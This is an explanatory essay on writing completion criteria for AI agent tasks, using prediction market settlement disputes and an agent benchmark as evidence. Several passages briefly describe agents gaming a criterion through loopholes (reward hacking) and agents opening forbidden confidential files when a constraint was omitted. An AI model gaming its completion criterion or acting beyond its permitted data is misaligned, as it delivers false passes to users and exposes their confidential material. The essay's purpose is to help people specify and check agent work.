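# Writing completion criteria for AI agent tasks: lessons from prediction market resolution disputes

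## How prediction markets settle bets, and how agent tasks are judged finished

A completion criterion is the stated condition under which an AI agent's task counts as done, such as "all the tests pass" or "the customer has the refund and a confirmation email". Prediction markets depend on similar conditions. They let people bet on whether an event will happen, and somebody has to decide whether it did before the market can pay anyone. That decision rests on rules written in advance, often for a situation nobody had seen yet. People who lose money over a reading of the rules tend to object, and some platforms let them do so formally, which has produced a large public record of written conditions going wrong.

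### The event contract

The basic instrument is a yes/no event contract. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) describes the common design, in which the contract pays $1 if the event occurs and nothing otherwise. Suppose a trader buys a Yes share for 40 cents. If the event happens on the contract's terms, she receives $1 and makes a 60-cent profit. Otherwise she loses her 40 cents. Over many such bets she breaks even if the events happen 40% of the time, which is why people read the price as a probability. If she thinks the real chance is 55%, she expects to make 15 cents a share before fees (0.55 × $1 − $0.40), and her buying pushes the price up.

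Someone else holds a No share in the same contract, which costs about 60 cents and pays $1 if the event doesn't happen. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) explains that users of Polymarket, the exchange that supplies most of the evidence on disputes, can always swap one digital dollar for a Yes share plus a No share. The pair is therefore worth exactly $1, so whatever one holder gains at settlement, the other loses.

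A contract pays according to its written condition, including the deadline, so the same event can settle some contracts Yes and others No. On 21 February 2026, a week before the United States struck Iran, 25 Polymarket contracts were still open on whether a strike would happen by various dates. A Yes share for 28 February cost 20 cents, and one for 31 December cost 75. The strike came on the 28th. The seven contracts with earlier deadlines settled No, and the other 18 settled Yes.

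Whoever writes a prediction market question also writes its resolution criteria, the rules that fix how the contract settles. Polymarket says its rules name a source for the outcome, give an end date and cover edge cases, and it warns traders that the rules, not the title, determine the result. Once the outcome seems known, a proposer submits it with a bond, which they lose if the proposal is wrong or premature. Anyone can challenge the proposal in the next two hours by posting a bond of the same size. If nobody does, the proposal stands and winning shares pay $1. This arrangement is called an "optimistic oracle". A challenge opens a second round of proposing. The question goes to a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA only if somebody challenges the second proposal too. A dispute takes four to six days in all.

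Some contracts need none of this. Polymarket settles its short-term price bets, such as whether bitcoin will end a given hour up or down, by comparing two readings from one price feed. An unchanged price counts as Up. The same readings always give the same result, so traders can dispute only the feed itself.

Polymarket's international exchange runs on a blockchain and takes cryptocurrency. Since the end of 2025, the company has also run a separate exchange for Americans, which takes dollars and operates under the US derivatives regulator. Polymarket's main rival, Kalshi, is a regulated American exchange that also trades in real money. Kalshi had about two-thirds of the two companies' combined volume in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Polymarket is in a high-stakes race to win back trust* (2026). Kalshi's staff settle its contracts against sources named beforehand, and a review committee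 handles unclear cases.

Metaculus, the third relevant platform, takes no bets. Forecasters submit probabilities and receive scores for accuracy, and some tournaments pay cash prizes. Metaculus says it is not a prediction market, and only its administrators can resolve a question. A forecaster hurt by a bad resolution loses points and possibly a share of a prize, but no stake, because forecasters don't put up any money.

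### What an agent receives, and who checks the result

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. It takes a step, such as running a command, searching the web or editing a file, reads the result, and chooses the next step. It continues until it concludes that the work is finished, gets stuck, or reaches a limit on time or cost. It then usually reports back in a few sentences. The full record of its steps is called the trace.

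The task specification is everything the agent is told about the job: the goal, the context, the constraints and the completion criterion. For example, a shop owner might want an agent to fix invoices that show the wrong date. Her goal is correct dates, and the context is the shop's code and one faulty invoice. A sensible constraint would be to leave the customer database alone. The completion criterion might be that the faulty invoice, when regenerated, shows the date in the customer's time zone and all existing tests still pass. A hurried request might contain only the goal, leaving the agent to guess the rest.

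Anthropic's *Define your success criteria*, a guide for developers building on language models, recommends criteria that are specific, measurable, achievable and relevant. It gives "safe outputs" as an example of a bad criterion and suggests instead that a content filter should flag less than 0.1% of 10,000 trial outputs for toxicity. The new version adds a measure, a sample and a threshold, but it also replaces "toxic" with "flagged by our filter". This change of meaning is easy to miss because the new version looks so much more rigorous. The guide is about whole applications, where a developer can tolerate a small failure rate. A completion criterion is used to judge one piece of work, and in that respect the event contract is a closer model.

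An agent's report that it has finished is only a claim, and whatever tests that claim is the grader. The grader may be a program that runs the agent's code, a person who reads the result, or a second language model that applies a rubric (a list of separate criteria). In everyday use, the grader is often the person who asked for the work and gives it a quick look, and some work goes out unchecked.

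During training, the developer has the model attempt many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make behaviour that scored well more likely. A grader's mistake can therefore change how the model behaves on later tasks, whereas in everyday use it lets one bad piece of work through.

### How far the comparison goes

| In a prediction market | In an agent task | Job |
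|---|---|---|
| Question writer | Task author | Writes the condition |
| Resolution criteria | Completion criterion | States what counts |
| Proposer | Agent reporting "done" | Puts forward a verdict |
| Challenger | Reviewer, if there is one | Contests it |
| Resolver | Grader | Decides |
| Payout | Acceptance of the work, or a training score | Follows from the decision |

The comparison in the proposer's row is loose. A Polymarket proposer posts a bond and can lose it by being wrong, whereas an agent that wrongly reports "done" has posted no bond.

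A bigger difficulty is that a trader usually watches the event, while an agent produces it. If a contract uses a vague word, the outcome is usually the same as it would have been anyway, and the vagueness matters only at settlement, when the wrong people may be paid. An agent reads the vague word before it starts and acts on some interpretation of it, so it may build the wrong thing. It may have honestly misread the word, or it may be satisfying the condition while doing little of the intended work (reward hacking). There are exceptions among traders, such as a politician's aide who bets on what the politician will do, but the difference generally holds.

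Prediction markets also have traders on opposing sides. Yes and No shares add up to $1, so any gap in the rules that could flip the result is worth money to someone, which gives that person a reason to read every line. Many agent tasks have only one interested party, the person who asked for the work. Nobody profits by showing that the criterion was defective, so the defect may go unnoticed. This is probably the strongest reason for task authors to study market disputes, because traders have done adversarial reading that nobody will do for them. The traders' incentive is also a reason for caution, because they will fight over distinctions that no sensible client would care about.

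A grader used in training may judge thousands of attempts, whereas a contract settles only once. If one attempt in a thousand stumbles on a loophole, it can earn a reward, which makes the next attempt more likely to use the same loophole. Market disputes offer little guidance on that problem. But the developer can read the first hundred graded attempts, see that the grader is wrong and fix it before continuing, whereas the writer of a contract can at best issue a clarification to people who have already bet. An agent job that someone runs once, for a real purpose, is much more like a contract.

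### How many bets end in a dispute

Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, downloaded the record of every market that Polymarket's data service listed on 27 October 2025. They found 558 disputed markets among 140,582, or about 0.4%. Trading in the disputed markets came to about $972 million. Over $200 million of that was in one market, on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July 2025. The total overstates what people stood to win or lose at settlement, because trading volume counts a share again each time it changes hands.

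Disputes have since become more frequent. More than 1,150 Polymarket bets had triggered disputes in 2026 by mid-May (Osipovich and Kessler, 2026, *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes*), already more than in all of 2025 (Chepkova, 2026, *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*). Bloomberg counted 230 disputed contracts settling in April 2026, up from 79 six months earlier, according to Outlook Money's *How Nine Crypto Wallets Influence Billion-Dollar Polymarket Disputes*. These figures don't show that the rules have got worse, because the platform was growing very quickly over the same period, and more markets will produce more disputes even if the quality of drafting doesn't change.

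Yellow's *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Ghost Returns As Israel Bet Sparks Outrage* quotes a Polymarket spokeswoman's statement that only 0.2% of the company's betting contracts trigger a vote. That is half the 0.4% dispute rate in Wen and colleagues' data, but both figures can be right because not every dispute leads to a vote. On Polymarket's own description, a first dispute leads only to a new proposal, which may well go through unopposed. Wen and colleagues' denominator also includes markets that were still open and could not yet have been disputed, so the share among finished markets would be somewhat higher than 0.4%. The two figures also come from different dates.

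A third count also happens to give 0.2%. Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy*, collected the blockchain records up to 1 September 2026 and found 4,334 disputes against 2,123,464 proposals. This rate is per proposal, so a market that two people challenge in succession adds two disputes and two proposals. Dividing the same disputes by all 3.29 million entries in their catalogue gives 0.13%, but about a quarter of those entries show no trades in the main trading records. Kota gives a much higher figure for the UMA system in general, about 1.5% of proposals, but the direct count from the blockchain is better evidence for Polymarket itself.

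Sport accounts for 31.5% of the disputes Wen and colleagues studied, politics for 20.4% and cryptocurrency for 16.7%. ACDC's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) classes 22,185 of the 435,672 markets that settled between January 2021 and mid-March 2026 as political, or roughly 5%. Political markets therefore appear among the disputes about four times as often as their numbers would suggest, although the two sources use different dates and sorting methods. But political markets also carried more than a third of all the money wagered, so relative to the money they are, if anything, under-represented. The stakes may draw challengers more than anything peculiar to political wording does.

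The disputed markets in Wen and colleagues' data drew an average of about $1.7 million each, while ACDC puts the average for all settled markets at about $109,000 and the median below $6,000. A dispute seems to need both a doubtful outcome and someone with enough at stake to contest it, so the absence of disputes in the other 99-odd percent of markets doesn't show that their rules were clear. In many of them the outcome was obvious, and in many others hardly anyone had a reason to check.

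Some evidence suggests that wording is not to blame for disputes. Wen and colleagues gave four language models the rules and dates of 549 disputed and 549 undisputed markets, mixed together, and asked which would end in dispute. The best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes arise mainly from developments in the world, such as conflicting reports and slow official confirmation, and that clear drafting does not play a decisive part. The experiment doesn't quite support that conclusion, because the models' failure to predict disputes depends on their own abilities as much as on the rules. A rule that doesn't cover conflicting reports is also incomplete from the day it is written, even if nobody can see the omission until reports conflict.

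## Wording the condition: terms, thresholds and the title

A written condition can go wrong in three ways, and each needs a different fix. If a term has several meanings, the writer has to pick one. If the condition leaves out a requirement, the writer has to notice and add it. Sometimes the condition is clear but measures something other than what its title describes, and making it more precise doesn't help.

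*Types of specification problems in forecasting*, Gil's 2021 essay for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, sorts the same problems into two categories. An ambiguous question has no clear specification, whether because a term is loose or a rule is missing. A misaligned question may be clearly specified, but its literal wording departs from its intent. Gil's example of ambiguity is a 2016 bet between two people on whether a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly of cultured meat for under $100 by the end of 2021. When the bet came due, it was unclear whether "regularly" applied to the last weeks of 2021 or to any earlier period, and what counted as a restaurant. One candidate was a company's test kitchen that at first gave the food away. The bettors appointed an arbiter, who was still unsure after ruling. Besides the price limit, the bet needed a numerical threshold for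 "regularly", such as at least two days a week for a month.

### Zelenskyy's suit

In February 2025 a reporter in the Oval Office asked Zelenskyy why he wasn't wearing a suit. He answered that he would wear a *kostyum* after the war. As Polymarket Guide's *Market Overview* notes, the Ukrainian word also covers uniforms and matching outfits, so the term was ambiguous before anyone had bet on it.

Polymarket ran one market on whether Zelenskyy would wear a suit by 31 May 2025, and another for the period from 22 May to 30 June. The market tracker Struct carries the rules of the earlier market, and Accrue's *Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July?* carries those of the later one. The rules differ only in their dates. Both sets name "a consensus of credible reporting" as the source. They require an authentic photograph or video of him in a suit, not one generated by AI or edited, but they don't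 define "suit".

In May Zelenskyy wore a dressier outfit than usual, and holders of UMA tokens voted that it wasn't a suit. On 24 June he arrived at a NATO summit in a black blazer, a collared shirt and suit trousers. Most media outlets that covered the outfit called it a suit, according to DL News' *Polymarket bettors clash over $14m Zelenskyy suit dispute*. Holders of Yes shares argued that under the rule, only the press's description counted. The other side replied that the jacket was too stylised, he wore no tie, and voters had already rejected a similar outfit in May.

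The market's first result, on 1 July, was Yes. After nine days and several disputes by traders, the final result was No. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports total trading of $242 million, more than 57% of it in the last six days, after the market should have settled. Nothing Zelenskyy wore by then could affect the result, so those traders were betting on how the voters would interpret the word "suit". A menswear expert told *Wired* that the outfit met the technical definition of a suit, but that most people wouldn't think of it as one.

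The clause on credible reporting made things worse because it could be read in two ways. A source clause normally establishes facts, which nobody disputed here because the photographs were everywhere. The Yes side took the clause to settle the meaning of the word as well. One more sentence would have ended the argument. It could have defined a suit, for example as "a jacket and trousers of the same cloth, with or without a tie", or explicitly left the question to the press: "if most of the following five newspapers call it a suit, it is one". Either sentence might have produced a silly verdict, but traders would have known what test applied when they bet.

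### Cardi B's performance

During Bad Bunny's halftime show at the Super Bowl on 8 February 2026, the rapper Cardi B danced on a porch set with other celebrities. She mouthed the lyrics but had no microphone, according to the law firm Steptoe. Cohen's *Prop bet chaos* (2026) reports that traders had put $47.3 million into Kalshi's market on who would perform and more than $10 million into Polymarket's, counting bets on every possible performer. Front Office Sports' *Cardi B Is Cautionary Tale for Prediction Markets* (2026) attributes over $5 million of Polymarket's total to Cardi B, and Kalshi wouldn't give its figure for her.

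Kalshi's rules, which *Did Cardi B 'Perform' During The Super Bowl Halftime Show?* quotes, defined "performs" in two incompatible ways. One passage included dancing, singing and DJ-ing, but a later list of things that did not count as a performance included dancing on stage without singing or playing an instrument. One aggrieved trader argued that the exclusion applied only to the noun "performance", and that the contract was about whether Cardi B "performs". This is hair-splitting, but the text left room for it. The rules also had a numerical threshold, excluding performances cut short before 30 seconds, but it did not help because the dispute was about what she had been doing, not how long she did it.

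Kalshi declared the outcome ambiguous and settled at the last price before it paused trading, 26 cents for a Yes share and 74 cents for a No. In the same notice, it ruled that celebrities who had only danced in the background had not performed. So Kalshi had apparently decided which of its two lists prevailed, but still couldn't determine whether Cardi B had sung. Someone who had paid 60 cents for a Yes share got back 26, so the settlement was not quite a refund, though Bloomberg Law's *Kalshi, Polymarket Diverge on Handling of Iran War Predictions* (2026) describes it as essentially one. One Yes holder complained to the federal derivatives regulator and asked for $3,700.

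Polymarket's rule had the opposite defect. It required only that she perform "live and in person" during the show, and left open whether performing had to include singing. At some point Polymarket added a note that taking part without singing was enough. Traders complained that the note appeared after the show, which raises a separate question about changing rules once people have bet. The market resolved Yes and stayed Yes after a dispute. A Yes contract therefore paid a dollar on Polymarket and 26 cents on the other exchange for the same few moments of dancing.

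Both contracts would have settled as No if their terms had said "Performs means sings or raps into a microphone, or plays an instrument", and as Yes if they had said "Performs includes dancing on stage" with no exclusion further down. Steptoe advises exchanges to test their terms before trading opens against surprise appearances and partial participation, both of which are easy to foresee for a halftime show.

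### The Iran peace deal

Polymarket also offered contracts on whether the United States and Iran would reach a "permanent peace deal" by various dates in 2026. This time the writers had defined the difficult word, "permanent". Chepkova (2026) reports in *Polymarket's $354M Iran Dispute Exposes Prediction Markets' Settlement Problem* that the agreement had to state explicitly that hostilities had ended or would permanently cease, and that temporary agreements didn't qualify.

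Over the weekend of 13 and 14 June, both governments announced a deal in the form of a memorandum of understanding. Traders had by then put more than $345 million into the question, according to Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Traders Clash Over $345 Million Iran Peace Market* (2026). In the wording that Ynet's *Bettors threaten lawsuit over Polymarket's Iran deal ruling* quotes, the memorandum declared "the immediate and permanent end of military operations" but also committed the two countries to negotiate a final agreement within 60 days. Holders of Yes shares pointed to the first clause and holders of No shares to the second.

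Both sides read the definition correctly, but it was incomplete. It covered permanent and temporary deals, but not a preliminary deal that ended the fighting for good and left the terms of peace for later. It didn't specify whether the agreement had to be final. Adding "A preliminary agreement counts if it declares a permanent end to hostilities" would have favoured Yes, and adding "only a final agreement counts" would have favoured No.

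A second argument concerned the contract with a 15 June deadline. Its rules required an official signing, or public confirmation by both governments that they had signed. Losing traders say neither had happened by then, and that President Trump signed only on 17 June. That day he told reporters that it was a memorandum of understanding and that he would go back to bombing Iran if he didn't like it. More than 99% of the voting power already backed Yes, The Block reported in *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026).

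The contracts settled Yes. Calcalist's *Was the Iran deal real?* reports that trading across all the deadlines totalled $478.91 million and that some of the losers intend to go to court. A later contract, on whether the two countries would physically sign the deal by 30 June, shows how much detail is needed to define a signature. Under the rules that Struct reproduces, an authorised representative of each country had to sign, and electronic signatures didn't qualify. The two countries could sign separate documents, as long as both accepted the same underlying agreement.

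Under the rules, the outcome depended on what the agreement declared, not on whether the fighting stopped, so a contract with "permanent peace" in its title could properly settle Yes while the war continued. The verdict looked absurd to the losers partly because the United States and Iran were still attacking each other weeks later.

### Clear rules that answer another question

A clearer case of this mismatch was a Kalshi market that ran to 1 January 2023 under the title "Will student loan debt be forgiven?" Its careful rules defined broad debt relief and required that the relief come through a law or an executive order. In August 2022 the Biden administration announced broad relief, but it relied on powers that an existing law gave the education secretary. Traders who had correctly predicted the policy lost their money because of its legal form, which the title didn't mention. Courts then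 blocked the plan before it had cancelled any debt, which was a better reason for a No, but not the reason those traders had been surprised. Kalshi later added a notice about the requirement to the market's page.

Fixing this market required either changing the title to "Will a law or executive order forgive student debt?" or accepting relief by any act of the federal government. Defining its terms more tightly would not have fixed it. Gil gives an older example, a contract on whether North Korea would launch a missile. North Korea did, but the contract settled No because its rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which wouldn't comment on intelligence matters.

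Gil also explains who loses out when the rule doesn't match the question the asker meant. If forecasters notice the mismatch, they predict the outcome under the rule, and the asker gets a forecast of something they didn't care about. If forecasters miss it, they lose points or money, but the asker gets a forecast of the real question. Similarly, an agent that follows the letter of a misaligned criterion delivers the wrong thing and passes. An agent that follows the evident purpose may do what its user wanted and still fail, and in training that failure makes it less likely to consider the purpose next time.

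Curing ambiguity is in tension with avoiding misalignment, because every added clause removes some doubt but is also another place where the rule can diverge from the title. The student debt market is an example of what careful drafting can do. Gil suggests that some ambiguity may be worth keeping when a trusted arbiter can rule by the spirit of the question, though that arrangement has its own problems.

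### Drafting advice and the clairvoyance test

Most of the remedies are already in Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*. Metaculus asks writers to define their terms without worrying about being pedantic, and to be concrete about what the resolver should and shouldn't do, preferably with examples. The title should not mislead readers about how the question might resolve. Amounts need units, such as nominal US dollars or thousands of kilograms, and times need a time zone. Writers should also check that a question is consistent throughout, which would have caught Kalshi's two accounts of dancing.

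The advice on units matters for agents even when a criterion includes a number. "Make the page load 20% faster" leaves the agent to guess which page to speed up, on what connection, and whether to improve the typical visit or the slowest one. It will probably pick whatever is easiest to measure.

Metaculus recommends a final check called the clairvoyance test, which it credits to the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. The writer asks whether someone who could see the future would be able to say for certain that the condition had been met. "Will Country X be at war with Country Y?" fails, because countries now fight without declaring war and call it something else. The suit question also fails, because the photographs were public and people still argued about the answer. When a question is too broad to pass, Metaculus suggests replacing it with several narrower ones. Instead of asking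 whether the United States will decline as a world power, a writer might ask whether it will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's GDP rankings before 2050.

Suppose someone tells an agent to "clean up the repository", where a software project's files and their history are stored. A clairvoyant could see every file as the agent will leave it and still not know whether the repository was clean. Cleaning up might mean deleting unused code, reformatting what remains, removing abandoned branches (parallel versions of the project), or purging large files from the history. These range from harmless to hard to undo. A version the clairvoyant could judge would be: "On the main branch, no file is larger than 5 megabytes and the project's code checker reports no unused functions. Every test that passed before still passes. All other branches are unchanged."

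The test exposes loose terms well, but it exposes a missing requirement only if the writer happens to imagine the awkward case, such as a settings file that looks unused because only the release script reads it. It does not protect against misalignment. Kalshi's debt rule would have passed easily, and so would the repository criterion above, even if the owner was annoyed by the jumble of folders, which the criterion doesn't mention. A quick additional check is to show someone the title alone, ask what they would expect to find when the work is done, and compare the answer with the rule.

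### What each fault costs an agent

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the first two faults directly in *AM-BENCH*. They took 48 tasks with checkable results, such as transcribing audio or setting folder permissions, and wrote seven versions of each. One version was complete. Each of the other six had an ambiguous or missing goal, context (here, mainly which inputs and tools to use) or set of constraints. For example, in the complete version of one task, the agent had to count the lines in a file and submit the number. In the version with an ambiguous goal, it had to provide "a suitable summary" of the file, and in the version with a missing goal, it was told only where the file was.

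Five language models attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses (the software that feeds a model its context and runs its tools), for 20,160 attempts in all. Huang and colleagues scored each attempt for completion, meaning that the agent had produced the required result and taken the required steps, and for compliance, meaning that its log contained no forbidden action. An attempt succeeded only if it passed both checks. They always scored against the complete version of the task, including anything the agent hadn't been told.

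| Version of the task | Completion | Compliance | Success | Fall in success (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 51.5 |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 64.0 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 48.7 |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 57.1 |
| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 42.8 |
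| Constraint missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 76.5 |

In all three parts of the specification, leaving something out did more damage than wording it loosely. Compared with agents given complete instructions, agents given poor context used about 62% more text on average, plausibly because they were searching through candidate sources, but succeeded less than a third as often.

The zero in the last row needs careful interpretation because, in the worked example, Huang and colleagues removed the ban on certain confidential files and also invited agents to use any validation material that looked useful. The agents then failed for opening files that they had, in effect, been encouraged to open. This shows how little agents can infer about an unstated limit, not that they disregard limits. Either way, a user's confidential files can end up in the output.

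The completion column is more worrying, because agents completed the task as often without the constraint as they did with full instructions. A user who checked only the finished product would have accepted work that broke the rules every time. When the goal was missing, most attempts visibly failed, so the user would at least know something was wrong.

A better model doesn't reliably make up for damaged instructions. The two OpenAI models in the study, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, had the highest success rates with complete instructions but ranked fourth and fifth out of five on average across the damaged versions.

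Letting agents ask questions helps much more when the goal is missing than when a constraint is missing. Agents in the experiment could ask for clarification but got no reply, which partly explains why they completed so few tasks when the goal was missing. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each attempt that contained a question with the same system's average result on the complete task. This raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when a constraint was missing, because agents seldom asked what they were forbidden to do. Huang and colleagues therefore advise users to state the permitted actions and data first, then the required result, then the inputs.

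## Naming the evidence and the deadline

A condition such as "The customer has the refund" is clear, but a grader still has to know whether to check the shop's payment system, the customer's bank statement or the agent's own message, and on what day. A complete criterion therefore states a fact, a source that shows it, a deadline for the fact to become true, and a deadline for the source to show it. Writers tend to merge the two deadlines, which is harmless as long as the evidence appears as soon as the fact is true.

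### Strategy's bitcoin sale

Polymarket ran a series of contracts on whether Strategy, formerly called MicroStrategy, would sell any bitcoin by various dates. The company owned more than 840,000 bitcoin, and its chairman, Michael Saylor, had promised never to sell. Orrery's *MicroStrategy sells any Bitcoin by May 31, 2026?* reproduces the rules of one contract, which would settle Yes if Strategy sold any bitcoin by 11:59 p.m. Eastern Time on 31 May 2026, and No otherwise. The primary source was "information from MSTR and on-chain data", meaning the company's own statements (MSTR is its stock ticker) and the public record of bitcoin transfers. A consensus of credible reporting would also count.

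On 1 June, Strategy disclosed in a regulatory filing that it had sold 32 bitcoin, for about $2.5 million, between 26 and 31 May. The price of a Yes share jumped from 10 cents to about 80, according to Galaxy (2026), a digital-asset company that held Yes shares. One trader bought about 700,000 shares at around 76 cents, expecting a safe profit of about $168,000. Polymarket then posted a note on the contract, saying that nothing had confirmed a sale within the time frame and that "confirmation achieved outside of the market's time frame does not qualify". The Yes price fell below one cent within seconds.

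Traders twice challenged a proposed resolution of No, so the question went to a vote of UMA token holders. The cryptocurrency exchange MEXC reports that No won on 3 June with 98.6% of the voting power, which is measured in tokens, not people. A month later, two holders of Yes shares sued Polymarket in New York for breach of contract, according to The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026). They want the $1 per share that a Yes resolution would have paid.

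The argument for Yes is based on the wording of the rules. The condition was that Strategy "sells" bitcoin, not that it announces a sale. The rules listed the company as a primary source, and the company dated the sale to May. They set no time limit on the evidence.

The argument for No is that the market has to settle at some point. If evidence can arrive at any time, a No is never safe, because a sale in May might come to light in August. On this view, the deadline has to cover the evidence as well as the sale. Protos' *Strategy’s BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray* (2026) reports that somebody had proposed No before anyone noticed the filing, and the proposal was reasonable given what was public at that moment.

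The text of the rules supports Yes better than No. Galaxy calls Polymarket's note a retroactive rule change, and its reading of the rules is sound, although the company had money on Yes. The No side did find a real gap, because evidence needs some cut-off, but that cut-off doesn't have to be the same minute as the event's. Under Polymarket's note, a sale at 11:58 p.m. on 31 May would have counted only if it became public within sixty seconds.

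The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale Puts UMA's Token-Voting Oracle* (2026) points out that the contracts for 30 June and 31 December settled Yes without a dispute. Either reading gives Yes for these contracts, because both the sale and its disclosure came before their deadlines.

Galaxy proposes that every market should carry a label, event-based or confirmation-based, and a standard of evidence, both fixed before trading opens. An event-based rule for Strategy could have read:

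> The market settles Yes if Strategy sells any bitcoin by 11:59 p.m. Eastern Time on 31 May 2026 and evidence of the sale is public by 11:59 p.m. Eastern Time on 14 June. The 31 May deadline applies to the date of the sale, not the date of its disclosure. If the evidence gives only a range of dates, the whole range must fall before that deadline. If no such evidence is public in time, the market settles No, and later evidence does not change the result.

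The sentence on ranges is there because Strategy disclosed only a six-day period. If the period had run from 26 May to 2 June, traders would have argued even under an event-based rule. A confirmation-based rule is shorter: "The market settles Yes only if Strategy has publicly disclosed a sale by 11:59 p.m. Eastern Time on 31 May 2026." With that rule, the market's title should be a question about whether Strategy will *announce* a sale.

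The length of the confirmation window should depend on the source's publishing schedule. Two weeks would have been more than enough here, because Strategy disclosed the sale the next day. But listed American companies publish accounts only once a quarter, so a sale that wasn't announced separately might not appear until August. A longer window catches more of these cases but ties up traders' money for longer. Bitcoin's public record updates much faster, but it shows only that coins moved, and an owner can move coins without selling them.

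"Refund the customer by Friday" also leaves unclear which record the grader should check. The shop can issue a refund on Friday that doesn't show in the customer's bank account until the following week. A grader who checks the bank account on Friday will fail an agent that did the job, and one who checks only the shop's system may pass a refund that never arrives. A better version would be "The payment system shows a $40 refund issued by 5 p.m. on Friday, and the customer's statement shows it within ten days."

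### When the sources disagree

Venezuela held a presidential election on 28 July 2024. *Ambiguity in Prediction Market Resolution is Still Harmful* (2024) quotes Polymarket's rules, which gave "official information from Venezuela" as the primary source and added that a consensus of credible reporting "will also suffice". The government declared that Nicolás Maduro had won. The opposition published more credible figures, in which its candidate, Edmundo González, had won. Maduro's price fell from 84 cents to 57 as traders argued over the rules. The market, on which $6.15 million had been bet, settled for González on 6 August.

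The word "primary" suggests that the official result outranks the press. "Suffice" suggests that either source is enough alone, in which case each candidate had a sufficient source. The 2024 post tentatively favours paying out on Maduro because of the word "primary". Metaculus had a similar clause, which named the electoral council's official results "or other credible sources", and its administrators resolved the question for Maduro, so two platforms with nearly the same rule reached opposite verdicts. Manifold, a play-money platform, did better by asking whom the electoral council would declare the winner, which had only one answer even if the count was fraudulent.

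A contested official result was predictably one of the likelier outcomes, because the United Nations had already judged that Venezuela's 2018 election fell short of the minimum conditions for a credible vote. In *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, published by a16z crypto, Stanford political economist Andrew Hall opens with the Venezuelan case and proposes language models as judges. But a model would also have needed a rule about which of the two clauses prevails.

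One more sentence would have supplied that rule, such as "If the electoral council's declaration conflicts with credible reporting, the declaration takes precedence", or the reverse. The rule should also name the office whose information counts. A commenter on the 2024 post pointed out that "official information from Venezuela" could include the National Assembly, which had refused to recognise Maduro after the previous election.

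Agent instructions also often name two sources without ranking them. Suppose a buyer asks an agent to update a price list from "the supplier's catalogue or website". If the catalogue gives $12 and the website $14, the agent can use either price, and the buyer won't learn that they differed. If the buyer instead writes "Use the website, and list every item where the catalogue differs", the agent knows which price to use and the buyer sees each conflict.

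### Tracking a source or tracking the truth

Manifold's question and Polymarket's differed in what they were about, as well as in how carefully they were worded. Metaculus distinguishes questions about what a particular body does or declares from questions about the truth that use a source as an acceptable approximation. Its example of the first kind is how many electoral votes a candidate wins according to the Electoral College, whose decision is the fact in question. A question about COVID-19 deaths "according to the CDC", the American public health agency, is usually about the deaths themselves. Metaculus admits that the intention is often unclear.

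The distinction matters when the source fails. Unless a question specifies otherwise, Metaculus's administrators try to replace a source that is defunct, obsolete or inadequate with a functional equivalent. A writer can override this by specifying that the question resolves as Ambiguous if the source disappears, or that it tracks only what that source publishes.

A source can also be late or wrong while working normally. Hall describes a contract on the end of the 2025 US government shutdown, which paid according to the date the Office of Personnel Management's website showed that the government had reopened. President Trump signed the funding bill on 12 November, but the website did not change until the 13th, so traders who had correctly picked the 12th lost. Protos describes a worse case, a market on whether the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, would cut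 $3 billion of diversity contracts before March. The market's rules relied on a tracking website, which showed more than $3 billion because, Protos reports, the department had supplied false figures. If outsiders can edit a source, they can also tamper with it, as allegedly happened with an online map of the war in Ukraine.

These contracts were at least predictable for anyone who read the rules. That is the main reason to track a source, and it may be enough for a small bet. It is usually not enough for an agent task, because the person who asked for the work wants the bug fixed, not just a green tick on a status page. The criterion can still name the page as evidence if it also covers the case where the page is wrong: "The status page shows the service running. If the page is more than an hour old, send a request to the service itself and go by the response."

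When a question gives a date without a time zone, Metaculus defaults to Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). Under that default, the "by 31 May" deadline in the Strategy contract would have fallen at 8 p.m. in New York, four hours before Polymarket's cut-off. For questions that ask when something will happen, Metaculus uses the date on which the event met the criteria, even if conclusive evidence comes later, so it would have dated Strategy's sale to May. If the question specifies a period but not a point within it, the default is the midpoint, so an event known only by its day is recorded as noon UTC. Defaults like these are worth copying for anyone who gives agents many tasks, because people sometimes forget to specify the time zone.

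### Ranking the evidence of an agent's work

An agent's work leaves several kinds of evidence. The table ranks them by how much trust they deserve, using a restaurant booking as the example.

| Evidence | In the example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The resulting state of the world | The restaurant's records show the booking | How the agent got there, such as paying a deposit before the user agreed |
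| The trace | The log shows the agent submitting the form | What happened beyond the agent's tools, such as the restaurant rejecting the form |
| A model's judgement | A second model reads the log and rules that the booking suits the request | Whatever that model misreads |
| The agent's own report | "Your table is booked" | Whatever the agent overlooked or got wrong |

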